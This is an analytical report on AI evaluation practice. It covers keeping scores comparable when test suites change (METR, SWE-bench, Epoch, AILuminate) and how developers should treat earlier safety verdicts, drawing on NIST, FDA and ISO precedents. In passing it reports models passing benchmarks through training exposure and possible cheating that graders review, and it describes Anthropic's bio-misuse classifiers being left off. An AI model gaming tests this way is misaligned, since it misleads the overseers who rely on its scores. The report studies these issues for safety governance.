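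To avoid shortages, the FDA let hospitals keep using their old stock, and it expected old and new heparin to be in use together for about three years. Three manufacturers marked the new product with an "N" beside the lot number or expiration date, and a fourth, Hospira, gave it lot numbers beginning with 82 or higher. The FDA suggested that hospitals store the two versions separately and finish the old one first. It told clinicians not to raise doses automatically, but to consider the change when a patient needed rapid blood thinning, for example before a heart procedure.

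Studies in animals and human plasma later confirmed the 10% difference (FDA, 2010). Patients' responses to heparin already varied widely and doctors routinely adjusted doses, so the FDA thought the change was unlikely to matter for most people. It advised closer monitoring in special cases such as heart surgery and the treatment of children.

USP and the FDA were open about the change and had a good reason for adopting the international unit. But they published the laboratory confirmation six months after the new product went on sale, and in the meantime a busy nurse might have had only a small "N" to tell two strengths of the same drug apart. An AI developer can finish its bridging study before the new suite takes effect and give the new scores a different name. Otherwise, someone who remembers the old trigger of 50 could easily think a score of 40 on the new suite is safe, when it is equivalent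 to 58 on the old one.

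## How AI test suites have been replaced

AI testers have had to replace several widely used test suites since the start of 2026. METR did the most to keep old and new results comparable when it revised the tasks behind its "time horizon" estimates.

### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR runs each model several times on tasks of known or estimated length, then fits the curve

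probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve from item response theory, with human time standing in for difficulty.

METR's original suite, published in March 2025, had 170 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the wording or estimated length of 53 others. Most of the changed or removed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The new suite had 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take.

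METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system developed by the UK AI Security Institute. Changing the tasks and the software together could have made it hard to tell which change affected the results, as happened with NAEP's 1986 reading test, but METR checked the software separately by running five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes with Inspect. On the new tasks, three models got almost the same results with either system. METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation explained most of the changes in its estimates.

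It listed old and new estimates for seven models:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new tasks, the oldest models' time horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR had no strict rule for selecting the new tasks, so it thought their mix of difficulty was probably slightly different.

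The new estimates generally fell within the original margins of error, but this is less reassuring than it seems because those margins allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share 155 tasks, though METR edited some of them.

If a standard had required safeguards at a horizon of three hours, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold on the original suite and above it on the new one. Linear equating, applied to the logarithms of the seven pairs of estimates, converts a threshold of two hours on the original suite to about two hours and 26 minutes on the new one. With so few models, the right figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to three hours.

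METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. The others were no longer available, needed different software, or had never been close to the best of their time. Its trend since 2019 therefore combines old estimates for the earliest models with new estimates for later ones. METR says so, and it keeps both series and a dated log of changes on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so anyone who relied on the original figures can see how they changed.

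### New results from the same tests

METR revised its estimates again on 3 March 2026, using the same tasks and models. It had found that its curve-fitting mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made strong models' time horizons too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Weaker models were less affected, so a developer could not have corrected an old threshold by reducing every figure by the same percentage.

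METR (2026) then examined how much its other choices mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on the full suite, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR found that a handful of AI research tasks accounted for almost all of the difference, and suspected that the difference mostly showed how much a few tasks can affect the result.

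In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than it really did. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve became steeper. Under a standard that required safeguards above ten hours, better results on easy tasks could therefore have exempted the model. Before adopting a scoring formula, a developer should improve a model's recorded results one group of tasks at a time and check that its score never falls.

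Outside researchers have found further reasons not to treat a horizon as a fixed unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

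In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) examined uncertainty in the measurements of how long tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. METR's change of tasks in January had changed it by about 20%. The choice of tasks may therefore affect the trend more than the way METR times people, but a threshold stated in hours is sensitive to both.

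In its February progress report, METR (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. In May, it added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

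In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

These tasks cover judgement, which the older suites largely missed, so the two should probably not share a scale. They also make comparisons over time depend on the graders. If METR's staff come to expect more from an evaluation design, a later model could get a lower grade for equally good work. METR could check for this by mixing some of this year's designs, unlabelled, into next year's grading.

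### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI openly gave up comparability when it retired SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. It had released this set of programming problems in August 2024 to fix an earlier version that included impossible tasks, and it used the scores to track abilities for its Preparedness Framework. The Chinese edition of its announcement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

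An audit of one test suite examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the suite. At least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16% of the whole suite was faulty. A model that solved every sound task but none of the faulty ones would score at most about 84%. If a developer had set a trigger at 85%, a model might have reached it only by passing tests that rejected correct work.

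OpenAI found evidence that some models had seen a test suite's problems in training, which gave them details that the tests required but the instructions left out. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected this exposure. It stopped reporting scores on the suite, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead until it had built its own new tests.

A break was the right choice here because converting the old scores would have carried their errors into the new scale, and the best models' scores were the least trustworthy. But OpenAI recommended the successor, SWE-bench Pro, too soon. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in a similar way, judged about 30% of the tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation.

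If all of those tasks had been unsolvable, no model could have scored above about 70%. The leading models must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the suite. They may have memorized the answers, or some of the tests may have been too lenient. OpenAI could have found many of these faults by auditing a sample of SWE-bench Pro before recommending it.

### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

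A developer that relies on several tests still has some evidence when one becomes useless. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted to measure its own progress, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind. Epoch applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, so each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply it separates models. No model has to take every test. If some models have taken tests A and B and others have taken B and C, the index can compare A with C.

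This lets a developer convert a cut-off from one benchmark to another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model with an index score of 150 should get about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A developer that replaced ARC-AGI with WeirdML could lower a cut-off of 72% to 59%, provided that both benchmarks measured the ability it was worried about.

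The index keeps saturated benchmarks, but they have less influence on how strong models compare. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the difference between scores of 50% and 53% corresponds to about 0.6 points on the index, while the difference between 95% and 98% corresponds to about 4.5, so a small error near the top matters far more. Epoch assumes that scores vary less near the top, which only partly makes up for this. By its formulas, one score of 95% still leaves a model's capability more than twice as uncertain as one score of 50%. Epoch also excludes models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

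Epoch AI fixes the scale of its capabilities index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of the index's creators called keeping these values as benchmarks are added "the rough plan". Fixing two models keeps the scale's zero and unit in place, but every other model's score can move when Epoch adds data and recalculates. A standard that sets a threshold on the index should therefore specify the edition, and the developer should recalculate past models' scores whenever it adopts a newer edition.

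The index preserves comparability better than switching benchmarks does, as long as Epoch keeps adding harder tests. But it measures general ability, so a model could be unusually good at designing weapons and ordinary at everything else, and its overall score would hardly show it. Epoch publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, but a developer worried about weapons would need to build its own index from relevant tests.

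### Grades that depend on other models

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot gives responses that violate the benchmark's rules. MLCommons grades most systems against a reference system. A chatbot is graded "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, "Very Good" if it gives less than 0.5 times as many, "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, which is 0.1% of responses.

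The reference is a composite of the two best-performing models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and whose weights anyone can download. MLCommons describes "Good" as competitive "given the present state of the art". Suppose the reference system violates the rules in 2% of its responses, and MLCommons later replaces it with one that does so in 1%:

| Grade | Violations allowed, old reference (2%) | Violations allowed, new reference (1%) |
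|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Under 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Good | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | Above 3%, up to 6% | Above 1.5%, up to 3% |
| Poor | Above 6% | Above 3% |

A chatbot with violations in 2.5% of its responses would fall from Good to Fair without changing. For a developer whose standard requires at least a Good, the permitted violation rate would halve. The criterion could also loosen. If the safest small models became unavailable and the new reference had a violation rate of 3%, a chatbot could earn a Good with a rate of 4.5%. If the reference improved to a rate of 0.2%, the limits for Very Good and Excellent would be the same, and the two grades could no longer be distinguished.

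The advantage of relative grading is that grades would stay the same if MLCommons wrote harder prompts that doubled every system's violations, including the reference's. The WHO also measures samples against a reference, but it assigns each replacement reference a value that keeps the unit constant. MLCommons could similarly run the old and new references on the same prompts and adjust the limits to match. In the example, the new reference produces half as many violations, so the limits of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 would become 1, 3 and 6.

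MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the grades are relative. MLCommons requires anyone who quotes a grade to give the benchmark's full name, language and version, the system tested and the date they retrieved the result. These details fix the criterion only if the version number changes whenever the models used for comparison do. A standard that requires a "Good" on AILuminate without specifying a version contains an undated reference, so changes in other companies' models could change what the standard accepts.

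### What a test report should record

The set-up of a test can matter as much as its tasks. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A trigger set between those two scores would have been met on the adapted set-up but not on the standard one.

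NIST is writing voluntary guidance, called AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. The latest public version appears to be the initial draft, on which NIST took comments until 31 March 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices that make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to the draft for advice on testing models that use tools and work through long tasks. These tests raise extra questions about the model's reliability and how testers set up its tools and isolated computing environment.

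For a later team to repeat a test and compare the results, the report needs to include at least:

- The exact model version and its settings. On METR's original suite, two versions of GPT-4 had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, so the name "GPT-4" alone would not be enough.
- The elicitation, including prompts, the number of attempts, and limits on time and computing. METR checks whether a model had a large enough budget before it accepts the results.
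- The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. METR chooses one for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks.
- The scorer, including any corrections by people. METR's staff review runs in which a model may have cheated and can change the score. AILuminate uses a combination of AI models as its grader, so an update to one of them could change a chatbot's grade.
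- The item set, with the wording of every task and the result on each. A total score can't show which results came from the 53 tasks that METR later edited.
- The code that turned results into a score. Without it, nobody could have separated METR's 20% correction from a real change in the models.

Results for individual tasks are especially useful because testers can use them to estimate each task's difficulty. NIST demonstrated a statistical method for this in a separate report, AI 800-3, using 22 models and three benchmarks. A developer that has to keep the tasks confidential can still store them for later use and show them to an outside auditor.

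When two set-ups give different scores, the report should include both. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer should compare the higher score with the trigger, because people who misuse a model can also adapt their tools to it. The standard set-up is usually fairer for comparing models. If Astra's successor scored 85% on the standard set-up and the developer had recorded only Astra's 100% from the other one, the successor would look weaker even though it was almost 15 points better on the standard set-up.

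## Deciding what happens to earlier results

When a new test suite takes effect, the developer still has models in use that it cleared under the old one. Model A, for example, has only ordinary safeguards because it solved 46 of the original 100 cyber tasks, four short of the trigger. The developer has five options:

- Let the result stand indefinitely, which is grandfathering in its purest form.
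- Let it stand until a sunset date, after which it no longer counts.
- Convert the old score to the new scale.
- Retest the model.
- Restate the conclusion, if the developer now thinks it was wrong from the start.

If the developer tightens its standard but exempts every model it has already released, the amendment has no effect until the next release. The exemption can also extend to later models. The developer might clear Model A's successor because it is only slightly more capable than Model A, then clear the next model by comparing it with that successor. Even if each comparison were accurate, every model in the series would have been cleared on the basis of Model A's score on a retired test.

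### Grandfathering and sunset dates

NIST has tried both grandfathering and sunset dates with FIPS 140, its security standard for cryptographic modules. These are the hardware and software components that encrypt data and check digital signatures. An independent laboratory tests each module, and a programme that NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then validates it. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as plain text. If NIST had cancelled all the old validations at once, many government systems would have officially counted as unprotected.

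For a long time, NIST let old certificates stand. FIPS 140-2 replaced FIPS 140-1 in 2001, but some certificates under the older standard stayed on the active list until February 2017. NIST then moved them all to a "Historical" list and introduced a five-year limit for certificates generally.

NIST planned the next change more carefully. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives the schedule:

| Date | Change |
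|---|---|
| 22 March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
| 22 September 2019 | FIPS 140-3 takes effect |
| 22 September 2020 | The programme starts accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 |
| 22 September 2021 | It stops accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2, with an exception for some vendors that already had laboratory contracts |
| 1 April 2022 | The exception ends |
| 22 September 2026 | All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates go on the Historical list |

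Vendors could therefore use either standard for a year, and the exception gave some of them another six months to finish tests already under way. A FIPS 140-2 certificate stayed active for five years or until 21 September 2026, whichever came first.

NIST had reasons for this generous phase-out period. FIPS 140-3 made few major technical changes, so a certificate under the old standard was no sign that a module was unsafe. NIST also expected the selection of new modules to be limited for several years. In June 2024, it began issuing two-year interim validations for modules that vendors had submitted before January 2024, which helped reduce the backlog.

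NIST kept to its final date for FIPS 140-2, whereas USP postponed the end of its heavy-metals test by years. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that FIPS 140-2 validations moved to the Historical list on 21 September 2026, and NIST had not changed its schedule since June 2021. Vendors that had paid for new validations were not undercut by rivals that had waited for an extension.

The European Union's AI Act also uses a sunset date. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the most capable models, the duties include testing the model and reducing any risks to society as a whole. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers need not retrain an older model to fix past actions if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but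 they must disclose and justify any gaps.

Two years is a much larger share of an AI model's life than of a voting machine's. Developers replace models so quickly that many with the later deadline may leave the market before it arrives. For these models, the sunset date has the same effect as permanent grandfathering. The guidelines also treat further training by the same provider as part of the original model's life, so an updated model may keep the later deadline.

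The Act is more lenient towards many AI systems in its "high-risk" category, such as those that screen job applicants. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules apply, its provider generally has to comply only after making a significant change to the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by a fixed deadline.

Two fair arguments for leaving old results alone are that customers may have built products on a model because the developer had cleared it, and that retesting takes staff away from newer and probably more dangerous models. These arguments are stronger when an outside body changes the rules. An AI developer writes its own standard, so it has little reason to be surprised by a revision.

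Another reason not to grandfather a model indefinitely is that a released model can become more dangerous as people find better prompts and tools for it, whereas a new syringe doesn't make a medicine more toxic. A score of 46 with the best tools of January is weak evidence of what attackers could do with the same model in December.

### What an old result can still support

An expired result can still be useful. NIST's *Validated Modules* distinguishes Historical certificates from revoked ones. An agency should not put a Historical module in a new system, but it may keep one in an existing system after weighing the risk. Agencies may not use a module at all if its certificate has been revoked.

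AI developers need the same two labels, because a test can be out of date without its earlier results being wrong. If a developer retires a test suite because it is too easy for newer models, Model A's score is still an accurate record of its performance. But the score was never good evidence if the developer discovers that the testing software was broken when Model A was tested.

When someone reports a specific flaw in a validated module, NIST and its Canadian partner pass the technical details to the laboratory that tested it. If they confirm the problem, the module can lose its active status. They also investigate the laboratory's methods, which is sensible because the same mistake could have affected other modules. An AI developer that finds a scoring error in one model's results should likewise check every verdict that relied on the same scorer.

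NIST has a finer set of labels for encryption algorithms, in a publication called SP 800-131A. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a draft of its third revision, define four of them. A developer could adapt them to test results:

| Status | Meaning for an algorithm | Possible meaning for a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Approved for use | It can support a new release decision |
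| Deprecated | Still usable, but with some risk that the data's owner must weigh | It can support a decision if a named person accepts the risk in writing |
| Legacy use | Usable only on data that someone has already protected, for example to decrypt an old file | It can help explain past decisions and trends, but cannot support a new one |
| Disallowed | No longer allowed for the stated purpose | Nobody may rely on it for that purpose |

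The words "for the stated purpose" let NIST forbid an algorithm for signing new documents but still allow people to use it to check old signatures. Similarly, a developer could keep an old score in a progress chart after it stops accepting the score as evidence of safety.

Under the draft, software makers should by default trust data handled under "legacy use" no more than data with no protection. The draft also notes that restricting decryption does not keep a weakly encrypted file secret, because the weakness exists whether or not an authorised user opens the file. The best remaining option is to warn the user. Similarly, a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can withdraw its old verdict and warn people, but it cannot add safeguards to copies already downloaded.

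NIST often announces a change of status years ahead. In the 2024 draft, it proposed retiring one family of functions at the end of 2030 and asked readers whether that date would be too burdensome. In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan to replace algorithms that a quantum computer could break. The plan deprecates two of the most widely used kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

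When an algorithm's status changes, NIST decides separately when to stop accepting new modules that use it and what to do with existing certificates. For one old method of generating RSA keys and signatures, it stopped accepting modules on 31 August 2020 and moved existing certificates to the Historical list the next day. For an older group of RSA key-exchange methods, it stopped accepting modules at the end of 2020 but set no date for moving existing certificates. A developer can do the same when it replaces part of a suite. It might stop relying on a faulty biology test at once but keep relying on sound results from an old coding test for another year.

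A rule that allows existing uses but forbids new ones needs a definition of "new". NIST's own wording varies. Its notice on Historical certificates says agencies should not include the modules in new procurements, while its general guidance says agencies may buy them for older systems. For an AI model, "new use" could mean a new customer, a new product or a new ability such as web browsing. The developer should probably count at least new products and new abilities, since either can give the model ways to cause harm that the original assessment didn't cover.

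A result that depends on another result should expire when that result does. When a cryptographic module relies on functions in another module, NIST moves the dependent module to the Historical list once the other module's certificate expires, even if the dependent module's own certificate has years left. Similarly, a developer that clears Model A's successor by comparing it with Model A should give both verdicts the same sunset date. Otherwise, the developer could keep clearing new models on the basis of a retired test.

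Other bodies that rely on a result may need their own transition. US voting systems had to use modules with active certificates, but a module that was active when the manufacturer chose it could become Historical before the voting system finished testing. Under the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026), officials consider such systems case by case if the manufacturer submits them before 1 January 2027. The manufacturer must justify its choice, list the alternatives it considered and show that the module still meets current guidance on algorithms. From that date, the commission will refuse any new application that contains a Historical module, and it makes no exception for revoked modules at any time.

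This exception is a good way to handle tests under way when a standard changes, because it has a closing date, covers only people who had already started, and requires evidence that the old component is still safe. An AI developer could apply the same terms to a model that is halfway through testing when a new suite takes effect.

### Retesting and its limits

A retest does not always have to repeat the whole original assessment. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security. Independent certification bodies audit organisations against it and issue certificates that normally last three years. In October 2022, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a new edition, which reorganised the list of 114 security controls into 93, including 11 new ones.

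The International Accreditation Forum, which coordinated the bodies that oversee certifiers, gave organisations three years to move to the new edition. From May 2024, certifiers could no longer use the 2013 edition for first-time certification or renewal. All remaining certificates under that edition expired or were due for withdrawal on 31 October 2025. An organisation that renewed in April 2024 might have had a certificate dated to 2027, but it still had to move to the new edition by October 2025.

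The auditors concentrated on what had changed, checking the organisation's analysis of the gaps between the editions, its updated risk plans, and whether any new controls it had chosen worked. They could do this during a regular audit by adding as little as half a day, or a full day if the audit was only a yearly check. Certificates lasted as long as the transition, so every organisation had at least one regular audit in which to make the change.

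When an amendment adds tasks and leaves the rest alone, an AI developer can test only the additions and keep its earlier results. If a new cyber suite keeps 70 old tasks unchanged and adds 30, the developer could run a previously tested model on only the 30 new tasks and combine the results. This works only if it kept the result for each old task and still uses the same tools and number of attempts. Otherwise, it would be combining scores from two different tests.

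USP is stricter about products that already exist. Manufacturers may generally adopt a new or revised standard before its official date unless USP forbids this. But USP's requirements apply to a medicine from production until its expiry date. On the ordinary reading, tablets made in November must meet a standard that becomes official in December if they are still on sale. USP does not require the manufacturer to retest every batch, but any batch that anyone tests must pass.

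The regulator can soften the effect, as the FDA did in 2009 when it let hospitals use up their old heparin. That exception made sense because the old heparin still worked, but it would have been indefensible for heparin that contained the deadly adulterant.

Early adoption is useful, but it lets a manufacturer or developer choose between two tests. Suppose a model's true capability is exactly at the trigger on both the old and new suites, so random error gives it a 50% chance of scoring below the trigger on each. If the errors are independent, it has a 75% chance of doing so on at least one. A developer that ran both suites and reported the lower result would therefore loosen its standard while both were accepted. Developers should choose a suite before testing or, if they run both, act on whichever result requires more safeguards.

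A sunset date also has to leave enough time for the retest. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives a recent example from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its developers released a version with two quantum-resistant algorithms in April 2025, but the validation certificate arrived about 19 months later, in November 2026. Of 854 FIPS 140-3 records that Hurst had collected by December 2026, only 23 covered either algorithm. Companies that buy finished products must then wait for their suppliers to adopt a validated version, which Hurst says can leave them with no way to meet a deadline.

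Most automated AI tests take far less time than long laboratory trials. A suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each needs 1,000 runs, which a developer can carry out in parallel. But they cannot repeat a long laboratory trial for every old model after every amendment. Developers should keep old models and their testing software for as long as a verdict depends on them.

### Anthropic's restated risk rating

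Sometimes the test was sound, but the developer reached the wrong conclusion because it had missed something else. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a rating of "very low but not negligible" to the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons. It based this rating partly on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on checks of the users it exempted from those classifiers.

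In August, the company disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logs, so no reviewer would have seen a warning.

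Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

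The search is fairly reassuring, but if staff find no misuse in 30 randomly chosen conversations, the rate in the whole group could still be as high as about one in ten. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, and a testing role would have given that person an excuse to ask dangerous questions. Staff should therefore have read all 378 conversations from the exercises, which would not have taken very long.

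Anthropic now rates the February risk as low, up from the very low it originally published. It thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that there were other unknown problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, calls the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Most news coverage emphasised an increase in the company's current rating for misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue harmful goals of its own, but The Next Web thought the revised February rating was more serious.

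The change to the misalignment rating was different because it described the new reporting period and did not change the February verdict. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic could have said only that it had fixed the gap in April. Readers would then have compared later reports with a February verdict that the company no longer believed.

The restatement does not seem to have overturned Anthropic's decisions. The February report's overall summary had already described all its priority risks as "low", and the report concluded from this that the company's work was worth the risk. Still, a restatement should say explicitly whether any release or safeguard would have been different. It should also appear beside the original verdict, because people will keep finding and citing the old document. When later evidence changed METR's review of the same February report, METR published the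 original and updated reviews together, with an appendix explaining the differences.

Restating a result can make an honest developer look worse than one that never checks. thezvi wrote that mistakes at least as bad as those in Anthropic's August report were to be expected, but that it was surprising the company disclosed them all. Regulators and customers should bear in mind that a developer that has published many verdicts over several years and never corrected one has probably not looked very hard for mistakes.

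### Converting or retesting Model A

Model A's developer has no reason to think it made a mistake, so it can start by converting the old score to the new scale. The formula from the bridging study turns 46 into 30, which is below the new trigger of about 33. But this alone is no evidence that Model A would pass the new test. The old trigger was converted with the same formula, so a converted score always falls on the same side of the new trigger as the original score did of the old one.

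The developer needs to know what Model A would score on the new test. Suppose actual scores differ from converted ones with a standard error of 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for Model A is then about 24 to 36. Since this includes the trigger of 33, the developer must retest the model.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that Model A would reach the trigger is roughly 15%. This estimate is optimistic because, with a standard deviation of 10 on the new suite, a standard error of 3 requires a correlation of about 0.95 between the two suites. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard error would be about 4.5 and the probability would be close to 25%.

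The developer would not need to retest every old model immediately. With a standard error of 3, the interval stays below the trigger for any model that solved 42 or fewer of the old tasks. The developer could let those results stand for a limited time and focus on the close cases.

The retest should use the version of Model A that people are using now, with the same number of attempts as before and the best tools now available, even if those tools raise the score. The developer should also commit to a single retest, because a model with a 50% probability of scoring below the trigger on each test has an 88% probability of doing so at least once in three independent tests.

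If Model A scores 35, it needs the stronger safeguards even though it has been in use without them. The standard should set a deadline for the developer to add them and specify what happens in the meantime. Pausing new uses for 30 days is reasonable if the worst likely outcome is a break-in at one company. If an attack could shut down hospitals, the developer should restrict the model at once.

### Choosing an option

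Retesting is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that a retest would reverse the verdict, H is the harm that the reversal would prevent, and C is the cost of the test in the same units. For Model A, p is about 0.15, so the developer should retest unless the test costs more than about 15% of the harm it could prevent. A model that solved 34 of the old tasks has a converted score of 20, for which the formula gives a p below one in 100,000. That figure is too low to take literally, because a faulty test or a new way of using the model is far more likely, so even a very low score should eventually expire.

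US officials have used a similar sequence of questions for Historical cryptographic modules. FedRAMP (2022), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, accepts a module that is already in testing as a replacement. If the replacement is still in development, the cloud provider must check whether there is a known way to exploit the old module. If there is none, the provider records the dependency and asks officials to approve a timetable for replacing the module. If there is one, the provider records an open risk and considers switching to a different module.

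The following table does the same for AI test results. A score is "close" if the 95% interval around the converted score includes the trigger. The time limits are judgement calls.

| Still in use? | Converted score | Worst plausible harm | Cost of retesting | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Any | Mark the result as historical, and retest before any return to use |
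| Yes | Clearly below the trigger | Limited | Any | Let the result stand for up to 12 months |
| Yes | Clearly below the trigger | Catastrophic | Low | Retest within six months |
| Yes | Clearly below the trigger | Catastrophic | High | Let the result stand for six months, then require a new written case for safety |
| Yes | Close | Limited | Low | Retest within 90 days |
| Yes | Close | Limited | High | Retest within six months or add the stronger safeguards |
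| Yes | Close | Catastrophic | Low | Retest within 30 days, and allow no new uses until then |
| Yes | Close | Catastrophic | High | Add the stronger safeguards now |
| Yes | Clearly above the trigger | Any | Any | Keep the stronger safeguards unless a retest supports removing them |

The table applies only if the old suite was a sound test of the danger when the developer used it. If unsolvable tasks lowered the scores, or the suite missed an important route to harm, a low score is no reason to wait, and the developer should treat the result as close. If the developer finds that the original conclusion was wrong, it should also correct it publicly, even if the model is no longer in use.

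## Amending when a model is about to cross the line

When a model fails a standard that its own developer wrote, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals to the delay, while most of the harm from a loose standard would fall on other people. This conflict of interest always exists, but as a model nears a threshold, the developer also learns which wording would suit it. Nobody can tell a year ahead which of two reasonable wordings will be more convenient, but by the final week the drafters know roughly how the model scored and may, without noticing why, prefer the wording that lets it pass.

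A developer also learns most about a rule when it first has to comply. A security requirement may look sensible for two years and turn out to be unworkable only when engineers try to meet it. So although a last-minute amendment deserves suspicion, its timing alone doesn't show that it was wrong.

### Eight days in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. This standard is meant to prevent theft of the weights of models that could help someone with a basic technical background make weapons of mass destruction. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

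The amended footnote removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope. The term covers more people than it suggests, because it includes anyone with standing access to systems that process model weights and anyone who can request temporary access.

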